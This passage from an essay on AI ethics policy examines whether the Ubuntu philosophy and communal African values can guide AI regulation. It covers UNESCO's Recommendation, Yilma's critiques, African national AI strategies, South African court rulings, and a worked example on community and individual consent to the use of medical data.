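Even if the guidelines are mostly Western and somewhat individualist, it takes a further argument to show that anyone has been wronged. Critics usually rely on Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which comes in two forms. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts to make sense of an experience or explain it to others.

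Yilma classes the neglect of African ethics as testimonial injustice, arguing that people pass over it because it is African and not because of its quality. The surveys of guidelines can't establish that. If the staff of an American company wrote its AI principles without having heard of Ubuntu, they may have been parochial, but they didn't disbelieve anyone. To show prejudice, a critic would need a case where Africans made a proposal and others discounted it because of who made it.

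UNESCO's drafting comes closer to such a case. African experts raised the idea, their colleagues accepted it, and governments then rewrote it. But governments also rewrote much of the rest of the draft, and without knowing their reasons, nobody can tell whether the change came from prejudice, legal caution or ordinary bargaining.

Hermeneutical injustice better describes some of the likely harms. Suppose a company buys phone records and maps who in a village lends money to whom. The villagers may clearly understand that something of theirs has been taken. But if the law recognises only individuals, each of whom clicked "agree", the villagers have no accepted term for their complaint and a regulator has no category for it. A principle of collective privacy would have supplied that term.

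"Ethical colonialism" is a heavier accusation than epistemic injustice. As Yilma reports it, the accusation is that relying only on an Anglo-European morality of rational individuals is itself a form of colonisation, and leads to technology that keeps people in the Global South at the margins. This is an accusation about power, whereas epistemic injustice can also occur between colleagues of equal rank.

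Power is certainly imbalanced in AI, but it isn't clear that individualist ethics caused the serious harms that critics describe. Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Rathenau Instituut that people in West Africa label traffic images for self-driving car companies for almost no pay, in conditions she compared to sweatshops, and will never have access to the cars. She also described a digital doctor app that was introduced in Tanzania with data only from the Global North and took almost two years to become useful. Sweatshop labour violates individual workers' rights on any standard account, and an app that doesn't work for Tanzanians fails the most basic test of safety. In both cases the companies could have done much better by following the principles already in the guidelines.

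UNESCO's member states accepted part of the criticism. In the Recommendation's preamble, they acknowledged that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", and that this raises concerns about the neglect of local knowledge and value systems. The September draft also listed "ethical pluralism" among the things at risk, but the adopted preamble mentions only cultural pluralism, perhaps because "ethical pluralism" could imply that each country may choose its own standards.

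### The universalist reply

Defenders of the Recommendation can reply that it is not a Western text, because human rights belong to everyone, Africans helped write it, and every African member state was among the 193 that adopted it.

African practice supports the point about rights. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African states adopted in 1981, protects individual rights and also lists each person's duties to family and society. In 2021 the human rights commission that oversees the charter asked governments to take African values, including Ubuntu, seriously when regulating AI. Philosophers differ more. Claude Ake held that traditional African thought contains communal duties and no individual rights, while Kwame Gyekye gave the individual and the community equal moral standing. Ruttkamp-Bloem, a strong advocate of African ethics, insists that AI laws must comply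 with human rights and asks only for more care about how people in Africa understand those rights.

Most of Africa was under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. This gives critics good reason to doubt that its drafters consulted the world, but much less reason to call human rights foreign today, since two generations of African activists, judges and governments have used them, often against colonial or white-minority rule.

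Yilma finds that six of the expert group's 24 members were from Africa. Ruttkamp-Bloem told her interviewers that there were "four experts from each region in Africa", but Africa is usually divided into five regions, which would make 20 of the 24 experts African. She probably meant four from each of UNESCO's six regional groups, which would total 24. North African countries mostly belong to the Arab group, so two North Africans in Arab seats would bring the African total to six. That would reconcile the two accounts, but it is a conjecture that still needs to be checked against the membership list.

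On either count, Africans had between a sixth and a quarter of the seats. Ruttkamp-Bloem says earlier groups in the field had at most one African member. This makes it hard to argue that the West imposed the Recommendation. But AI ethics documents written by Africans do not necessarily reflect African ethics. Egypt's 2023 charter for responsible AI, for example, sets out five principles that Yilma considers common to Western guidelines.

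Adoption by acclamation is weaker evidence than participation. It shows that no government objected strongly enough to stop a voluntary text, and governments may accept one for many reasons, including the hope of technical help. A government's endorsement also doesn't show what its citizens believe about personhood.

The universalist reply therefore works well against the accusation of colonialism but less well against complaints about particular passages. African states' endorsement of the Recommendation doesn't make its paragraph on privacy adequate for a village whose records a company wants to buy. Governments could restore collective privacy alongside the individual right in a later revision without settling whether either idea is Western.

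## Whether Ubuntu is clear and shared enough to guide AI policy

A government that wanted to restore collective privacy based on Ubuntu would first have to know what Ubuntu requires. Yilma, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, doubts that anyone has worked this out. He asks whether Ubuntu contains specific norms, whether people can apply them to AI, and whether Africans share them, and his answers are largely negative.

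### Yilma's three questions

Yilma looks for norms but mostly finds lists of other broad words. Advocates explain Ubuntu as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, each of which needs as much explaining as Ubuntu does. He finds a more instructive list in the preamble to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (Resolution 473, 2021), which names Ubuntu, a "communitarian ethos", freedom from domination by another people, and freedom from discrimination. Yilma objects that Ubuntu is already a communitarian ethos and that the two freedoms are universal rights.

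Ubuntu's overlap with universal rights is a smaller problem than Yilma suggests. He counts an ethical perspective as African only if it is unique to communities on the continent, and few moral ideas from any region would pass a similar test. Fairness, for example, isn't unique to the West. A government choosing a rule for AI needs one that is clear and sound, regardless of who else believes in it.

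Yilma's point about application is harder to answer, because a software developer who reads that "a person is a person through other persons" doesn't learn what to change in the software. Yilma grants that engineers can build values into technology, but only after somebody has stated the values clearly. The meaning of Ubuntu also varies. Some writers treat it as a worldview and others as an ideology or a philosophy, and they have applied it to government, reconciliation and even business. According to research that Yilma cites, the maxim became the popular description of Ubuntu only in the early 1990s.

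Even Ubuntu's advocates describe it as chiefly southern African, while the African Union (AU) has 55 members across the continent. Yilma doubts that Ubuntu is well established even in southern Africa. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 called for Ubuntu in its closing passage on reconciliation, but the final constitution of 1996 doesn't mention it. Yilma cites a 2017 study by Christian Gade, who found that Ubuntu played no significant role in the country's truth and reconciliation process, although van Norren lists that process among Ubuntu's official uses. He also mentions attacks on African migrants in South Africa, but these are weak evidence, since people often violate norms they sincerely hold. Gade's finding matters more because it undercuts one of the main examples of Ubuntu being applied in a modern state.

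Some evidence suggests that communal values reach well beyond southern Africa. For *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025) surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries with a professional or educational interest in AI. Respondents often put communal relations above individual freedoms. But 90% had university degrees, and most had links to workshops on trust and AI in Namibia and Ghana, so they don't represent the continent.

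People can also hold communal values without subscribing to Ubuntu. *Whose responsibility?*, a review of work on responsible AI, lists two other African values alongside it: *ujamaa*, an ideal of cooperative economics, and *umunna*, which centres on family and social systems. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns that scholars who treat Ubuntu as Africa's only contribution to bioethics miss other African thought, such as work on mobility and encounters between peoples. Drafters of an instrument for the whole continent would therefore do better to name several traditions or state the demands they share.

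### Ubuntu in a modern economy

Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013), in *The end of ubuntu*, go further than Yilma and argue that Ubuntu's time has passed. They regard its promotion since the end of apartheid as the project of a new black elite that wants to restore the dignity of the black majority and forge a common black identity. They say that attempts by elites elsewhere in Africa to promote an authentic African way of life after independence always ended in public failure.

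They also argue that Ubuntu depends on small communities with little division of labour, where people know and rely on their neighbours. They call Ubuntu "obsolete" because industry and modern life have largely destroyed such communities. AI seems to strengthen their case, since a lender in Nairobi can use it to assess a million borrowers its staff never meet.

In *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, Metz (2014) replies that politicians' misuse of Ubuntu doesn't refute it as an ethical theory, just as Social Darwinism didn't refute evolution. He points out that Ubuntu has always included hospitality to strangers, which doesn't depend on a close-knit village. He also suggests modern versions of old customs such as *letsema*, in which neighbours moved from field to field harvesting one another's crops. A government could similarly ask builders, book donors and retired volunteers to create school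 libraries together.

Metz's example of a state office is the most directly relevant to AI. A clerk who applies fixed rules to numbered applicants shows them little fellowship. Metz still defends the practice because impartial rules let a state treat people consistently and look after far more of them. He thinks Ubuntu requires a decent balance between sharing a way of life with others and caring about how they fare.

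That reply keeps Ubuntu relevant to large institutions but makes it less definite. An agency could defend an automated benefits system as efficient care for millions, while claimants could attack the same system because no official ever hears them. Both sides could appeal to Metz's version of Ubuntu, and a regulator couldn't tell from "a decent balance" which of them is right. Matolino (2015) continued the dispute in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*.

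### What African governments have written

Yilma tested Ubuntu's influence by reading five national AI strategies.

| Strategy | How it deals with ethics | Trace of Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius, 2018 | Calls for a code of ethics, without naming an author or a date | None |
| Egypt, 2019 | Has no ethical framework; a 2023 charter interprets UNESCO, OECD and EU guidelines | None |
| Ghana, 2022 | Plans to review and pass on international guidance | None |
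| Benin, 2023 | Calls for legislation that takes account of "people, the planet, prosperity, peace", solidarity and other concepts | Indirect |
| Rwanda, 2023 | Promises practical ethical guidelines | None |

Yilma considers Benin's concepts largely similar to values associated with Ubuntu, but several of them more likely come from the preamble to the UN's 2030 Agenda, which contains the Sustainable Development Goals. The preamble's first four headings are people, planet, prosperity and peace, in the same order as Benin's concepts. The survey's one positive finding may therefore have little to do with Ubuntu.

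The negative findings have limits too. Yilma chose these five countries because no others in Africa had published a strategy in English at the time, and he acknowledges that the sample is small. None of them is on the southern African mainland, so the survey mainly tests whether Ubuntu has spread beyond that region. The 2021 AI blueprint from Smart Africa, a continental initiative, is stronger evidence because South Africa led the work and Yilma still found no trace of Ubuntu in it.

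Besides vagueness, another possible reason for these omissions is who did the drafting. Yilma notes that digital ministries led most of it, and suggests that teams with ethicists would have paid more attention to ethics of any kind.

Two continental texts name Ubuntu, and Yilma discusses both, although his conclusion says that no national or continental initiative apart from Benin's strategy refers to it or even implies it. His abstract fairly says that African AI policies "rarely" refer to Ubuntu. He reports that Resolution 473 defines it in a footnote as "the shared humanity that connects all of us to each other". He also quotes the AU's continental AI strategy, which foreign ministers adopted in July 2024 and which calls for ethical guidelines that respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality".

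Yilma thinks "respect" is a weak word here, since a government can respect a value by leaving it alone. Earlier in 2024, an AU advisory panel had recommended defining African AI ethics, but the ministers' strategy does not do so. The strategy's description of Ubuntu is also contentious, because many defenders of Ubuntu deny that it ranks the community above the individual.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights returned to the subject in the study it had called for in Resolution 473. Two commissioners, Solomon Ayele Dersso and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, led the work, according to the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria. The April 2025 draft names Ubuntu as a framework that brings together interconnectedness, solidarity, communality and respect, and calls for building African values into the design of AI. Yilma was disappointed with the draft, which devotes only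 a few pages to ethics and leaves African states and "stakeholders" to identify the values in question. The Commission has also cited Resolution 473 in its advice to the UN on military AI. Ubuntu thus has a place in official African thinking about AI, but officials have not yet turned it into specific rules for companies.

### How institutions could make Ubuntu specific

Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, propose keeping the existing AI principles and using Ubuntu to decide how to apply them. This more modest role avoids some of Yilma's objections. The principles need interpretation in any case, since Jobin and colleagues found that the same few principles appear across guidelines with different meanings.

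Their best example is autonomy. Instead of the usual individual reading, they adopt the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe's version of relational autonomy, in which the community actively helps people choose freely. If a bank's chatbot offers loans to farmers, the usual reading would require clear terms and a free choice, and the relational reading could add a few days' delay so that a farmer can discuss the offer with her cooperative.

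Gwagwa and colleagues don't work through a case in this much detail, and parts of their proposal are open to Yilma's criticism. They write that Ubuntu supplies virtues, procedures and desired outcomes, but they give communitarianism as the example of all three.

A defender of Ubuntu can also reply that dignity and fairness are vague until an institution specifies them. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay their loans at different rates. A bank can make its credit scores equally reliable for both groups or make mistakes at the same rate for each group, but it generally can't do both. The word "fairness" doesn't settle which it should choose, so a legislature, court or regulator has to decide. Vagueness can therefore be fixed, but fairness still has an advantage over Ubuntu because legislators and judges have been specifying what fairness requires for generations.

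South African judges have begun to do the same for Ubuntu. In *S v Makwanyane* (1995), the Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty for murder, and several judges relied partly on Ubuntu. Justice Pius Langa wrote that it entitles a person to "unconditional respect, dignity, value and acceptance" from the community. The interim constitution, which applied in that case, named Ubuntu, and judges kept using the idea after the final constitution left it out. In *Port Elizabeth Municipality v Various Occupiers* (2004), the court refused to evict people from shacks on private land, partly because the municipality had not seriously tried to reach an agreement with them. Justice Albie Sachs wrote that the spirit of Ubuntu runs through the whole constitutional order and "combines individual rights with a communitarian philosophy".

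These rulings weaken Yilma's argument from the final constitution, because an idea can guide a country's law without appearing in its founding text. But they don't establish that Ubuntu decides cases by itself, since the court in *Makwanyane* could have reached the same result from the rights to life and dignity alone. The eviction case is a more useful model because it connects Ubuntu with a procedure a court can check. A regulator could similarly require a welfare agency to meet claimants and look for a solution before it stops their benefits because of an algorithm's finding.

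Engineers need more detailed guidance than judges do. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) try to provide it in their January paper, *Beyond Abstract Compliance*. They treat trust in AI as a moral relationship between a system's developers and the people it affects. They propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means explaining openly why a system works as it does. They apply these at each stage of software development, from setting the goal to running the finished product.

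One of their two illustrations is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists would help choose the goal and the data, and would decide what counts as success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without delays in treatment. Testers would check whether anyone could use the advice to coerce patients. After launch, doctors would see the system's failure rates on a dashboard, and a committee would review its performance. The other is an AI tutor. The principles rule out a tutor meant to replace teachers from the start, because learning is a shared activity and pupils would lose a relationship.

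This paper is conceptual and, as it acknowledges, includes no built system, no trial and no way to measure trust. Its steps for developers answer Yilma's complaint that they wouldn't know what to do, but the paper can't show that the steps work.

Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a blog post on the use of Ubuntu in AI ethics, suggests the stricter test of asking what difference Ubuntu makes, since writers often bring it in after describing a problem without changing the analysis. By that test, the dashboard and the review committee are ordinary good practice. The rule against replacing teachers and the proposal that communities give collective consent to the use of their data owe more to Ubuntu. *Beyond the Algorithm*, on clinical AI in Africa, offers another example. A system might correctly identify a patient's risk but recommend a treatment that ignores her family obligations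 and her ability to follow it. Under Ubuntu, this would count against the system.

### When the community overrides one of its members

Collective consent raises a long-standing worry about communal ethics, that whoever speaks for the community can silence the rest of it. Mensah and van Wynsberghe raise it from an African feminist perspective in *Sustainable AI Meets Feminist African Ethics* (2025). As Afrika Techno Policy explains, they argue that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women. They also point out that the AI industry depends on mines and electronic waste sites, which often displace or harm women who farm and care for families. Co-Liberative Computing's *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South* adds health risks and unpaid labour to these harms. If male elders welcomed such a site in the name of harmony, the agreement could hide serious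 harm to women.

Mensah and van Wynsberghe want to keep Ubuntu but revise it so that it attends to power between men and women. Other philosophers have argued that Ubuntu leaves room for the individual. *Ubuntu, umuntu and ubuntu*, a reply to Matolino and Kwindingwi, distinguishes *ubuntu*, the excellence people should develop, from *umuntu*, a human being with dignity. On that view, someone who disappoints the community may fall short of excellence but keeps her dignity.

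Suppose a hospital wants to use the clinic records of a village of 2,000 people to train an AI system that advises on antibiotics. After several meetings, the village agrees. One woman refuses, because her file mentions a stay in a psychiatric ward that her family doesn't know about.

If Ubuntu puts the group first, as the AU strategy's wording suggests, the hospital would probably get her file. The village has decided what is good for everyone, and her refusal looks like a failure of duty. But putting the group first could also mean requiring consensus. In that case, the village hasn't agreed yet, and her objection stops the whole project. The answer depends on whether the elders, a majority or everybody must consent, and the strategy's phrase "collective community over individuality" doesn't settle that.

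Under relational autonomy, her neighbours may explain the benefits, ask what worries her and offer to leave out the psychiatric notes, but the decision remains hers. Amugongo and colleagues combine collective consent with patients' control over the reuse of their data "without penalty", so the clinic couldn't move her down the waiting list for refusing. The 2025 survey paper notes that some research protocols in southern Africa already require consent from the community and then from the individual. *The Ubuntu Way*, on AI in health research, gives a reason for keeping both steps. In its account of African ethics, researchers owe people respect because those people belong to a community, so exploiting one of them also concerns the others.

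Relational autonomy risks turning guidance into pressure. If the woman's brother-in-law sits on the village committee, she can't explain her refusal without revealing her secret. She therefore needs a right to refuse without giving reasons, ideally without the committee learning that she refused.

UNESCO's Recommendation would also keep her file out, but for different reasons. Paragraph 11 requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis, to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and to fit states' obligations under international law. A village vote isn't normally a lawful basis for taking someone's medical file, and a hospital that has 1,999 other files hardly needs hers. But a statute that met these conditions could, for example, require clinics to report tuberculosis cases whether or not the patient agreed.

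The Recommendation and the two-step rule lead to different results if the village refuses and the woman agrees. The Recommendation treats informed consent as one valid basis for using personal data, and paragraph 11 gives the village no say over her data. A company could then recruit the villagers one at a time and undermine the group privacy that van Norren wants to protect. Requiring the village's consent first would prevent this, but it would also let the village stop a woman with a rare disease from joining a study that might help her, unless the rule made an exception for research that reveals nothing about her neighbours.
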